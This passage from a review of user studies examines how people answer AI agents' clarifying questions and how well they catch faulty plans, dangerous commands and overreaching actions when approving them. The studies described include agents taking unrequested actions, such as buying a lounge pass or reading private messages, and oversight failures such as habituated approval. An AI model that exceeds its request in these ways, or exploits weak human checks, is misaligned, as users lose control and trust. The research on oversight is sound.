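Mixtral also tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned. One participant who said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction got more than ten further questions about it. When they asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic emergency. The GPT-4 and Mixtral questioners had only a general instruction to ask something informative. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) instead treats choosing a question as designing an experiment to rule out as many candidate solutions as possible, which is close to the value-of-information methods described earlier.

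### Typing an answer or picking one

A second experiment did vary the way people reply. Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, studied how a client can prepare for a first meeting with a designer. After interviewing 11 design professionals, they built a tool that asks 17 questions about a client's organisation, such as its needs, budget and deadline, and tested it with 50 people acting as clients.

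The tool had four versions, each with 11 to 15 users. In two versions, a conversational agent running on GPT-4o mini asked the questions in a chat. The other two looked like an ordinary online form. One chat version and one form version accepted only typed answers. The other two offered choices for many of the questions, including lists of answers, pairs of opposite adjectives, images and colours. The agent wrote its choices to fit what the client had already said, while the form used a fixed set. Clients could still type an answer if none of the choices suited them.

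Clients rated the versions with choices as less dependable than those with typed answers, by about 0.5 points on a scale from −3 to 3. They rated the chat versions about 0.6 points lower than the forms for both dependability and efficiency. The versions did not differ significantly in how attractive, easy to learn, stimulating or novel they seemed. Clients felt about equally well prepared for the meeting whichever version they had used, with average ratings between five and six.

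Choosing from options takes less typing, but the clients' comments suggest that they rated it lower for dependability because they felt less in control. One wrote that the tool was "a bit too closed and mechanical" when the options didn't quite fit. The same person liked having a button for describing something in their own words, but had to wait for the agent after pressing it and would have preferred a text box that was open from the start. Another complained that some complex questions had few options while some simple ones needed little elaboration. Typing answers into the plain form also caused difficulty for one client, who was unsure how much freedom they had and doubted whether they had answered correctly.

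Choices seemed to improve the clarity of the answers. A researcher who didn't know which version a client had used scored the text from 0 for illegible text to 2 for complete sentences without significant grammatical mistakes. In the chat versions, answers scored about 0.36 points higher when clients had choices. Answers in the versions with choices were also 63 characters longer on average. But an option written by a language model is likely to be grammatical whether or not it matches what the client meant, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the designer would understand the client better. One industrial designer said that a single-word choice about brand values would still need an explanation. Others worried that clients would accept the agent's suggestions uncritically.

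Each version had so few participants that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in preparedness. The participants also had no real project, so they couldn't discover at the meeting that a neat answer was wrong. The complaint about the button may be the more useful finding for agents that offer options. If giving an open answer takes extra steps, a user whose preferred answer isn't listed has a reason to settle for a similar one.

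### How hard the question is to answer

How much work a question takes to answer depends on more than whether it offers options. "Would you like a table for six or seven?" offers two, but it could take several phone calls to find out whether the Chens' eldest son is coming. "What's your surname?" is an open question that takes a second to answer.

Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, in *The Effects of an Agent's Clarifying Questioning Behavior During Task-guidance and Collaboration*, varied how hard an agent's questions were to answer. In virtual reality, the agent told 54 people which shelf to put each patterned cube on, sometimes after asking about its pattern. One group answered yes/no questions, such as whether there was a star on the cube. A second group counted the stars, and a third worked out how many more squares than stars there were. Everyone did three rounds of 30 cubes, with a question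 on every cube, every third cube or every fifth.

On average, people rated the mental demand of yes/no questions at 21 out of 100 and counting at 26, but arithmetic at 52. The difference between yes/no questions and counting was not significant, even though counting requires a person to supply an answer rather than confirm or deny one. On a separate rating of effort, however, yes/no questions were significantly easier than counting.

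Difficulty had a worse effect when questions came often. People took longer and reported more effort and frustration with frequent hard questions, but they tolerated frequent easy ones fairly well. They could also ignore the agent and look up the shelf in a manual on the wall. Most of the time they didn't, but among those who did, the estimated share of questions they avoided rose from 24 percent with yes/no questions to 59 percent with arithmetic, a result that only just reached statistical significance. How much people liked the agent and whether they would work with it again didn't differ significantly between conditions.

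The questions were about what was on a cube and had one right answer that anyone could see, so the results apply more to an agent that needs a fact than to one that needs a preference. They still show why it is too simple to assume that each form of question takes a fixed amount of attention. Choosing from a list of three insurance policies can take more attention than answering an open question about something the user already knows. Limiting the number of questions is sensible with either form. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier work on online shopping which found that people may be unwilling to answer more than 11 to 20 of an agent's questions.

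### Questions that users find worth answering

A harder question may still be welcome if it helps the user. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) let people request any short document. Requests included a divorce letter addressed to a cat and a message to repair a friendship after 20 years. A language model asked three follow-up questions and then wrote two documents, one using the answers and one using only the original request. Users saw both side by side without being told which was which.

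Sixty-five users produced 71 pairs of documents. They preferred the version that used their answers in 41 cases and the other version in 25, with no preference in 5. Users could then ask for changes to either document, and did so in 36 cases. In those cases, they preferred the version that used their answers by 18 to 13 after the changes, with 5 undecided, and the difference was no longer significant. This is partly because there were fewer cases, but several users also commented that the two documents had become more alike in quality. Their comments fit the argument in the theory section that an agent can learn from corrections to a first attempt as well as from questions. Letters suit this approach because nobody else sees the first draft.

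In a survey at the end, 59 percent of users disagreed that answering the questions was annoying after they had already explained their request, and 74 percent said the questions made them think about their request in new ways. One wrote that the questions would be valuable "even if I were still writing the letter myself". These figures may somewhat overstate how much users liked the questions, because users abandoned 14 of the 89 requests before finishing, and people who dislike questions are more likely to leave.

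Tix concludes that users valued open, thought-provoking questions more than simple requests for information. The evidence is users' comments and a pilot study in which the model often asked for details like the user's name or organisation. People saw little point in these questions because they could fill in the details themselves when editing. Tix then changed the instructions to make the model ask more insightful questions. However, the main study didn't assign some users to open questions and others to simple ones, so it can't show how much the kind of question mattered.

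The objection to asking for a name also depends on the task. A user can easily add their own name to a letter, but an agent booking a flight needs the name on the passport before it pays, and an insightful question about what the user hopes to get out of the trip can't replace that. Tix's finding is therefore most relevant to writing and planning, where part of the work is deciding what one wants. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that questions raised more new considerations for people thinking about when it is acceptable to steal bread or what makes an email address valid than for people describing their taste in articles.

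### When the right answer isn't on the list

An offered list can be wrong as well as short. One assumption in the theory section was that half the users would say so if their list lacked the right reading. Web search provides some evidence of what people do, because search engines sometimes show a question with clickable answers above the results.

Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, recruited 89 people for search tasks of this kind. In one task, the user was planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. The researchers wrote questions of three qualities and had pilot users confirm the ratings:

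- A high-quality question asked which Bellevue the user meant and listed five places, including the right one.
- A middling question asked whether the user wanted Bellevue in Nebraska, and offered "yes" or "no, Bellevue in Washington".
- A low-quality question asked what the user wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. All five of its answers, such as its history and address, were about the hospital.

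Clear options can still fail when the question rests on a wrong assumption. The low-quality question assumes the wrong Bellevue, so someone planning a holiday has nothing useful to click, though they can ignore the question and rewrite their search. By Zou and colleagues' counts, users clicked an answer about 26 percent of the times that a low-quality question appeared, compared with 63 percent for high-quality questions and 66 percent for medium-quality ones. Clicking added the chosen answer to the search, so a click on a hospital's address took the holidaymaker further from what they wanted.

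Low-quality questions also seem to have made people less satisfied with the whole session. People who saw no questions gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.33 out of 5. The average was also 3.33 when one high-quality question followed another, but it was 3.04 when a high-quality question followed a low-quality one and 2.97 when both were low-quality. There is no sign that good questions made people more satisfied than an ordinary search did. Ratings varied a lot between people, so these small differences are weak evidence.

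Search sessions also lasted longer with questions, averaging roughly 115 to 123 seconds depending on the order of good and bad ones, against 67 seconds without questions. People who saw questions found more relevant pages, about 2.5 to 2.8 per session against 1.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if both are real, questions helped people find more pages but not find them faster. When Zou and colleagues showed only the high-quality questions, sessions were shorter and users were more satisfied. An agent that can't write a good list of options should therefore consider either asking an open question or proceeding without asking.

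A search user loses little by ignoring a bad question, because the results are right below it. When an agent has stopped work to wait for a reply, the user has to pick an option, type a correction or give up, so search studies can't show how often people would pick the nearest wrong option. Survey researchers have long worried about a similar habit. Paludan and colleagues cite Jon Krosnick's proposal that respondents often give a merely acceptable answer because an accurate one takes more thought. They also cite Robert Frary's finding that free-text responses have higher internal validity than fixed choices.

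If the same habit affects users of agents, a list that lacks the right answer would do more harm than an open question whose answer the agent misunderstands. If a user who wanted the Vietnamese restaurant picks the Italian one from a list, the agent sees only that choice and can't tell that the user wanted something else. After an open question, the agent can still reread the user's own words in the conversation. A text box beside the options should reduce this problem, as the mock clients' comments suggest, but only for users who use it.

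### Less checking after an answer

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to users after they answer an assistant's questions, whereas the experiments above measured how much a question helps the agent. The researchers gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions, with two options each, before making a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation straight away.

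Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether they would rather fit it themselves or have someone do it, and either choice could meet the deadline. The recommendation always followed the preference the user had given, but two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that the user could fit themselves, as they had asked, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

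The researchers prepared all these texts in advance, so both groups saw the same kinds of faults equally often. The list of requirements stayed on the screen beside the recommendation, and the researchers instructed participants to compare the two. Participants could accept the recommendation unchanged or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
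| --- | --- | --- |
| Time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time deciding and writing requests | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the user named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
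| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one for naming the fault. People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and spent less time on the recommendation. They also accepted more of the recommendations, both right and wrong. The groups didn't differ significantly in general trust in the assistant or in the mental effort of judging its recommendations.

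Zheng and colleagues left the time spent answering questions out of the comparison, so not all of the time saved is a reduction in burden. Participants didn't seem to mind answering. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17 percent agreed that answering them took extra effort.

The location of the fault also mattered. Among people who had answered questions, 60 percent accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged when a question had touched on the faulty part, against 43 percent when no question had. They named the fault in 23 percent of the first cases and 37 percent of the second, while people who got no questions named it in 38 percent. So people who answered questions seem to have checked the untouched part about as well as those who got none, but missed more faults in the parts they had just discussed.

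Zheng and colleagues explain this with the theory of grounding, which describes how people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough to carry on. They can do this with a question, an answer and an acknowledgement. When the user says they would rather fit the lock themselves and the assistant then recommends one they can fit, installation may feel settled. The user then has less reason to check the delivery date, even though the assistant never asked about it. This would also explain why people reported fewer things to keep track of while their general trust stayed the same.

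Another explanation is that the recommendation suited people better. The parts that users had been asked about followed their own choices, while the remaining part followed one of two preferences at random. People may be more likely to skim a paragraph that fits their preferences than one that doesn't. They may also read faster about a choice they have already thought about. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a future one could by taking preferences from a stored profile, so that the recommendation fits the user without any questions.

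Because the preferences were random, the assistant guessed blindly on all three parts of every decision when it asked no questions. A real assistant could often guess better from past conversations, so asking might improve satisfaction less in practice. The blind guesses also led some people in the group without questions to reject a faulty recommendation because they disliked its style of hotel or car, without ever seeing the fault. People made requests based on preference for 19 percent of recommendations without questions and 11 percent with them. The gap between 39 and 52 percent therefore probably overstates how much worse people became at catching faults. How often people named the fault is a cleaner measure, and the difference between the groups on that measure could be due to chance.

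Participants left the faulty paragraph unmarked in 24 percent of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific problem. They didn't have to live in the apartment or pay for the car, so people might be more careful with their own money. But the experiment also made checking easier than it usually is. Participants had a list of their requirements next to the answer and instructions to compare the two, and few users of an agent have either. In a pilot study, only one of 21 people identified the error when an answer misreported its sources, while six of the same 21 identified a broken requirement.

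For an agent, this means a question can lower both the share of wrong proposals and the share of those that users catch. Suppose an agent that doesn't ask makes a faulty proposal in 20 percent of tasks. If users accept 39 percent of those, 7.8 percent of tasks go wrong. If the agent asks and users accept 52 percent of faulty proposals, it has to reduce its faulty proposals to 15 percent of tasks to do equally well. With the figures for naming the fault, it has to reduce them to just under 18 percent. A good question about an unclear wish could easily achieve that. But a question about who will fit the lock does nothing to prevent a late delivery, so for faults of that kind, asking only reduces the user's attention.

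The experiment had no group with open questions, so it didn't test whether typing a reply has the same effect as clicking an option. A user who explains a wish in their own words and then sees it reflected in the agent's answer may feel even better understood and check the answer even less. Or writing "I'll fit it myself, but it has to be in by Friday" may remind the user of the deadline and give the agent a second chance to notice it.

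Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should do extra checks on the parts its questions have touched, since it can identify them. They also suggest that the interface should show which requirements the system has actually checked, and warn against marking a whole topic as "covered". For the dinner with the Chens, an agent that has just asked "Thai or Italian?" should check for itself that the Italian restaurant has a table for everyone and fits the budget, because the user is now less likely to do so.

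The drop in checking also makes the theory section's combination of options and a plan less effective. There, users caught 70 percent of errors when they saw a plan, which cut their total time per job from 13.0 minutes to 6.6 when a missed error lost them 100 minutes. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the share of faults that people named was about a fifth lower after questions. The same drop with plans would lower the catch rate from 70 percent to about 55, raising the share of errors missed from 30 percent to about 45. The total would still be well below 13.0 minutes, so the plan would be worth showing if users read plans nearly that carefully.

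## Experiments on approving plans and single actions

Approval prevents an error only if the user notices it. The theory section assumed that users catch 70 percent of wrong plans, but experiments have found lower rates, from about 13 to about 60 percent.

### Editing plans and supervising the work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used a GPT-3.5 assistant to do six everyday tasks in a simulation. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a call to a flight-booking service. Participants earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

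About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, and the rest had to use it as it was. Independently of this, about half supervised the execution, which worked much like a series of permission prompts. They could approve each action, send feedback or replace the action with their own. For the others, the assistant carried out the whole plan without stopping. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

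The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole request and included every detail the assistant needed. Three of the six original plans were perfect, and the other three had a flaw.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Correct result, no involvement | Editing only | Supervising only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
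| Pay credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing significantly improved the currency plan and significantly worsened four others, including all three that were already perfect. The average share of correct results didn't differ significantly between the groups.

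Supervising the execution clearly helped with only one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting supervisors choose a different one raised the share of correct results from about 5 percent to only about 23 percent.

On a standard workload questionnaire, people who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who supervised the execution reported more effort. Those who did both took longer, so the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the expected 30.

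### Why editing repaired a weak plan and damaged good ones

The currency task was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single main step, but the assistant performed only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and stopped. A few of the participants who could edit the plan fixed this by splitting the step in two. Those who could only supervise the execution could not add the missing action, and none of them got a correct result.

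Editing can't improve a perfect plan but can make it worse, so it helps on balance only if users mostly leave good plans alone. He and colleagues point out that the plan didn't show how the assistant would turn each step into an action, so users couldn't easily tell which details mattered. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed". Participants pressed the button for deleting steps 394 times, more often than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some deletions were right, since the TV repair plan ended with a step the assistant couldn't carry out. But deleting a step also removed its sub-steps, which could contain a time or a name the assistant needed, and this probably explains some of the damage.

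The experiment may also have encouraged unnecessary changes, because participants were trained to edit plans and paid for good ones. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Users who normally just click "accept" would do less damage to plans but also fix fewer mistakes.

All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as well calibrated if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was well calibrated about 50 percent of the time on average in all four groups, which is what someone would score by trusting all six original plans. People who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13 percent of the flawed plans and about 13 percent of the perfect ones, so their distrust did not help identify the flawed ones.

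He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were plausible because they had a clear structure and covered most of the request. Editing the plans didn't help people judge them, perhaps because people got no feedback on their changes until the assistant started work, when it was too late to return to the plan. Editing did make people less confident about the plans, and supervising made them less confident about the execution, but neither made them better at judging whether the plans or execution were correct. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the final result was correct.

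GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current agent wouldn't skip a transaction because of how someone had numbered the steps. But users still can't see from a plan exactly how an agent will carry it out. The theory section would class these flaws as errors of method, which a plan was supposed to reveal. In that section, 10 percent of jobs contained such an error, and each missed error lost the user 100 minutes. If users spend 1.5 minutes reading each plan and catch 13 percent of these errors, they save about 1.3 minutes per job, which is less than the reading time.

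### One dangerous command among routine prompts

A single command is shorter than a plan, but users have to approve many more commands than plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial of the prompts that ask users to approve commands in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

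Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. About 17 percent stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that has since replaced these prompts for many users blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so most of them were recognisably dangerous.

The main strength of the design is that the researchers knew which command was dangerous. By contrast, if users of a deployed agent approve nearly every prompt, it may be because nearly every command is safe. Also, with this many testers, chance is unlikely to have shifted the overall figure by more than about two percentage points.

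It's harder to estimate the figure for people working on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. This would make them less careful than usual. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was blatant. Developers at work might miss a subtler one even more often.

The testers may also have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers". Anthropic's article doesn't say how often they refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 may have been refusing prompts more or less at random, as participants in the plan experiment seem to have done. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the trial to explain why it was moving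 users away from prompts. But Willison finds this result easy to believe, though he wants more independent confirmation of the company's other security results.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal that has no consequences. But about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so habituation during the session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may already have had the habit of clicking "allow" in other software.

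The fall might also have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and other people who saw it late. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Testers may also have learned, correctly, that the prompts were almost always harmless.

Approval prompts can still be worthwhile when users catch few dangerous commands, if the possible damage is great enough. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and that each prompt takes the user three seconds. If users catch 17 percent of dangerous commands, the prompts save time overall when a missed command would lose the user more than about five hours. If they catch 5 percent, the threshold is about 17 hours. The loss of a company's customer database would easily exceed both figures. Most of the dangerous commands would still run, though,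 so prompts should not be the only protection.

### What pilots missed

Experts can also approve things they should refuse. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation acted only with the pilot's consent, and every scenario contained a conflict that the pilot should have noticed.

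Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, describe two types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It might break a flight rule or call for a descent to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation responds to the clearance by doing less than the pilot expects, doing more, or carrying out the task in an unexpected way.

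The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so didn't refuse the action or step in. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which are like an agent's errors of method. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter attribute these results to a combination of two problems. The pilots had difficulty predicting what the automation would do, so they often had no clear expectation to check against. The automation also gave poor feedback, so its displays didn't draw attention to the conflict.

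This helps to explain why extra actions are so easy to miss. A user who asks an agent to book a table and text the Chens will look for both in the plan, so they can notice if the text is missing. But if both are correct in the plan and the agent also cancels a dentist's appointment that clashes with the dinner, the user has no reason to check for the cancellation.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots missed conflicts partly because they had high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. Pilots in Bhana's survey, by contrast, said that distrust made them more vigilant. One possible explanation for Olson's result is that pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so know less about what to expect from it.

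The pilots were trained professionals with far more practice using their automation than most people have with an agent. A user approving a plan at home may have more time than the pilots did, but someone who gets a prompt in the middle of other work is also under time pressure.

### What users need in order to catch an error

Together, these experiments suggest that users catch an error at approval only when the proposal shows the error, they have something to compare the proposal with, and requests are rare enough for them to read. No single experiment varied all three conditions, but each condition helps explain some of the failures.

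The currency plan listed both transactions, so users could not tell from it that the assistant would perform only one. Prompts to approve a single command can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)*, a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 cases in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script.

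Sometimes only the user has the information needed to judge a command. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which one command read a settings file. Reading the file exposes secret access keys if the user keeps them there, and is less risky if the user keeps them elsewhere. The agent can't tell which until it opens the file, and a user who has forgotten what is in it may not realise the risk either.

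Even a user with the right information has to compare the agent's proposal with the request. Participants supervising the trip to Japan had the original request but had to check the itinerary against it themselves. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study had their requirements on the screen, yet usually failed to name the fault in a recommendation.

The evidence about rare requests is less direct. In the browser game, players knew they were looking for threats, and about a third of the commands were threats. They missed only 11.7 percent of the obviously destructive ones, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent of their dangerous commands. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the people and commands were different. Anthropic's testers also saw many prompts, very few of them dangerous, so their result concerns rare dangerous commands rather than rare prompts. An agent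 can send fewer prompts, but as it improves, a smaller share of them will be about real errors, and users may expect those errors even less. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, though people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds.

### Better displays

If poor presentation is the problem, a better display should raise the catch rate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

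In the first study, people used the agent's existing display. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent made its estimate after it started searching, so participants couldn't have caught it by reading the original plan.

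The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 65 percent of wrong answers as wrong when the summary was a list of requirements and assumptions, 52 percent when it was a short text linked to evidence, and 39 percent when it was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is uncertain. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart emphasises the process, which may explain its low result.

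For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant evidence. Participants took about 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. They judged 77 percent of all answers correctly, up from 73 percent, but that is a difference of two judgements out of 48. They appear to have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, judging from the published figures. When they missed a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

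The study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the displays. They reviewed finished answers rather than approving actions in advance, although both tasks require finding errors in what an agent presents.

The higher confidence may be due to how the researchers filled in the new display. They based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green tick. This display makes the agent's reasoning easier to follow, but it repeats the agent's mistakes. Checking each requirement independently might work better. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step of the plan. In the currency task, this would have shown one action next to two transactions, making the flaw visible. They haven't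 tested whether users would notice it.

### Fewer requests

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways of asking for approval less often. In the experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a scripted day of emails, travel and other errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described every action in plain language. Participants had one of three arrangements:

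- They approved or denied all 18 actions.
- A language model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far.
- They set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". They then received 10.9 prompts on average.

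People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. With the model's filter, people blocked only 53.9 percent, even though the filter removed only prompts for acceptable actions and so raised the share of prompts about excessive actions from 39 to 70 percent. But 18 prompts may be too few to cause the habituation that a filter is meant to prevent, so the experiment can't show whether a filter would help someone who has already seen 50.

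People who set their own rules did worst, blocking about 40 percent of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who decided on every action approved 40 percent. Some of this gap may come from who saw the prompts, since people who chose "never" for private information weren't asked about it again. That can't explain all of it, because the agent read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with rules, counting both approvals and "allow" rules, but for only 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action.

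Yan's experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risks, as answering questions may have done in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Participants reported feeling in control in all three arrangements, so asking them how safe they felt wouldn't have revealed the difference. People with rules spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time spent setting the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who decided on every action, but this time saving wasn't reliable.

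These catch rates are much higher than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's trial, perhaps because the prompts described consequences in ordinary words and many concerned real problems. The rates may also understate how well people judged the actions, because an action that goes beyond the request can be welcome. Even among people who decided on everything, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

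Yan suggests using repeated approvals to write narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing the approval request with a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it.

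## Experiments on proceeding unless the user objects

With Yan's suggested countdown, the agent would act unless the user objected within a short time, but Yan's experiment didn't include one. Other researchers have tested the idea in simulators where one person supervises several drones. They compared management by consent, where the computer waits for approval, with management by exception, where it acts unless the operator objects in time. In most of these experiments, the choice between the two made little difference, apparently because operators answered nearly every proposal before time ran out.

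### Operators who rarely let the time run out

In the earliest of these comparisons, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) asked 12 people to find targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The computer's advice was right either every time or 95 percent of the time. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that people performed clearly better when the computer needed their consent to act than when it acted unless they objected or when they controlled the drones manually.

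Two larger experiments didn't repeat that result. Ruff, Guilfoos and colleagues describe them in a conference volume edited by Vincenzi (2004), *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*. In the first, 16 people each supervised two or four drones that flew themselves and sent back pictures. Software drew red boxes around suspected targets. The operator corrected the boxes, then accepted or rejected the picture. The operator also judged 16 proposed route changes per mission while watching for warning lights and unidentified aircraft. Under exception, the computer processed a picture by itself after 40 seconds and made a route change after 15 seconds.

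Performance differed little between consent and exception, and neither was consistently better. People took about 12 seconds per picture in both modes, so the 40 seconds hardly ever ran out. The number of drones and the accuracy of the software mattered more. People were slower with four drones than with two, and they made more errors when the software was right only 75 percent of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers gave 16 people four drones each and shortened the windows to 15 or 40 seconds for a picture and 10 or 15 seconds for a route change. The computer processed 1 percent of pictures without a reply when the window was 40 seconds, and 12.4 percent when it was 15. Consent and exception still didn't differ significantly overall, but under exception people rated the work as harder when the window was short, and they hurried to answer before it closed. Ruff and colleagues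 suggest that people felt pressed because a wrong action might go through if they were slow.

The risk depended on how accurate the software was. A mission with four drones produced 66 pictures, so the 12.4 percent that nobody checked came to about eight. If those eight were typical and the software was wrong on a quarter of pictures, about two errors per mission would go through unchecked. With software that was right 98 percent of the time, it would be about one error every six missions.

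*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management* (Reynolds, 2009) repeated the comparison with civil uses of drones in mind. The participants were 24 university students. Eight were training as pilots, eight were studying air traffic control and eight had neither background. The software was right 80 percent of the time. Under exception, it processed each picture after 15 seconds unless the student answered or pressed a button for more time.

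| Measure | Consent | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures judged correctly | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Time per picture | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| Self-rated awareness of the situation (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.19 |

None of these differences was significant, nor was the effect of the students' backgrounds. Judging from the published variances, the true difference in accuracy between the modes was probably no more than about two percentage points in either direction. The workload figures are less precise, with a margin of about seven points. Liu, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) report the same comparison in a journal article, *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies*, so it shouldn't count as a second result.

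The similarity isn't surprising, because no student let the countdown run out more than once. They had 15 seconds for each picture and needed less than four. Reynolds notes that someone who ignores the automatic option is doing the same job in both modes. A $100 prize for the best performer also encouraged everyone to answer quickly. Some students found the automatic option more of a nuisance than a help.

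Leaving a picture to the computer takes the full 15 seconds, so it is also the slow choice for an operator in a hurry. Reynolds cites an earlier experiment with the same missions and a smaller prize, in which people took an average of 4.6 seconds per picture under consent and 6.0 under exception. Leaving one picture in seven to the countdown would be enough to explain the gap. Accuracy was again almost the same, at 89 and 88 percent.

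The students caught a far larger share of the software's errors than Anthropic's testers did of the dangerous commands. But checking pictures was the students' main task, and one picture in five contained an error. An agent's user gets a notice while doing something else, and most of the actions announced will be right.

### An armed-drone experiment reported three times

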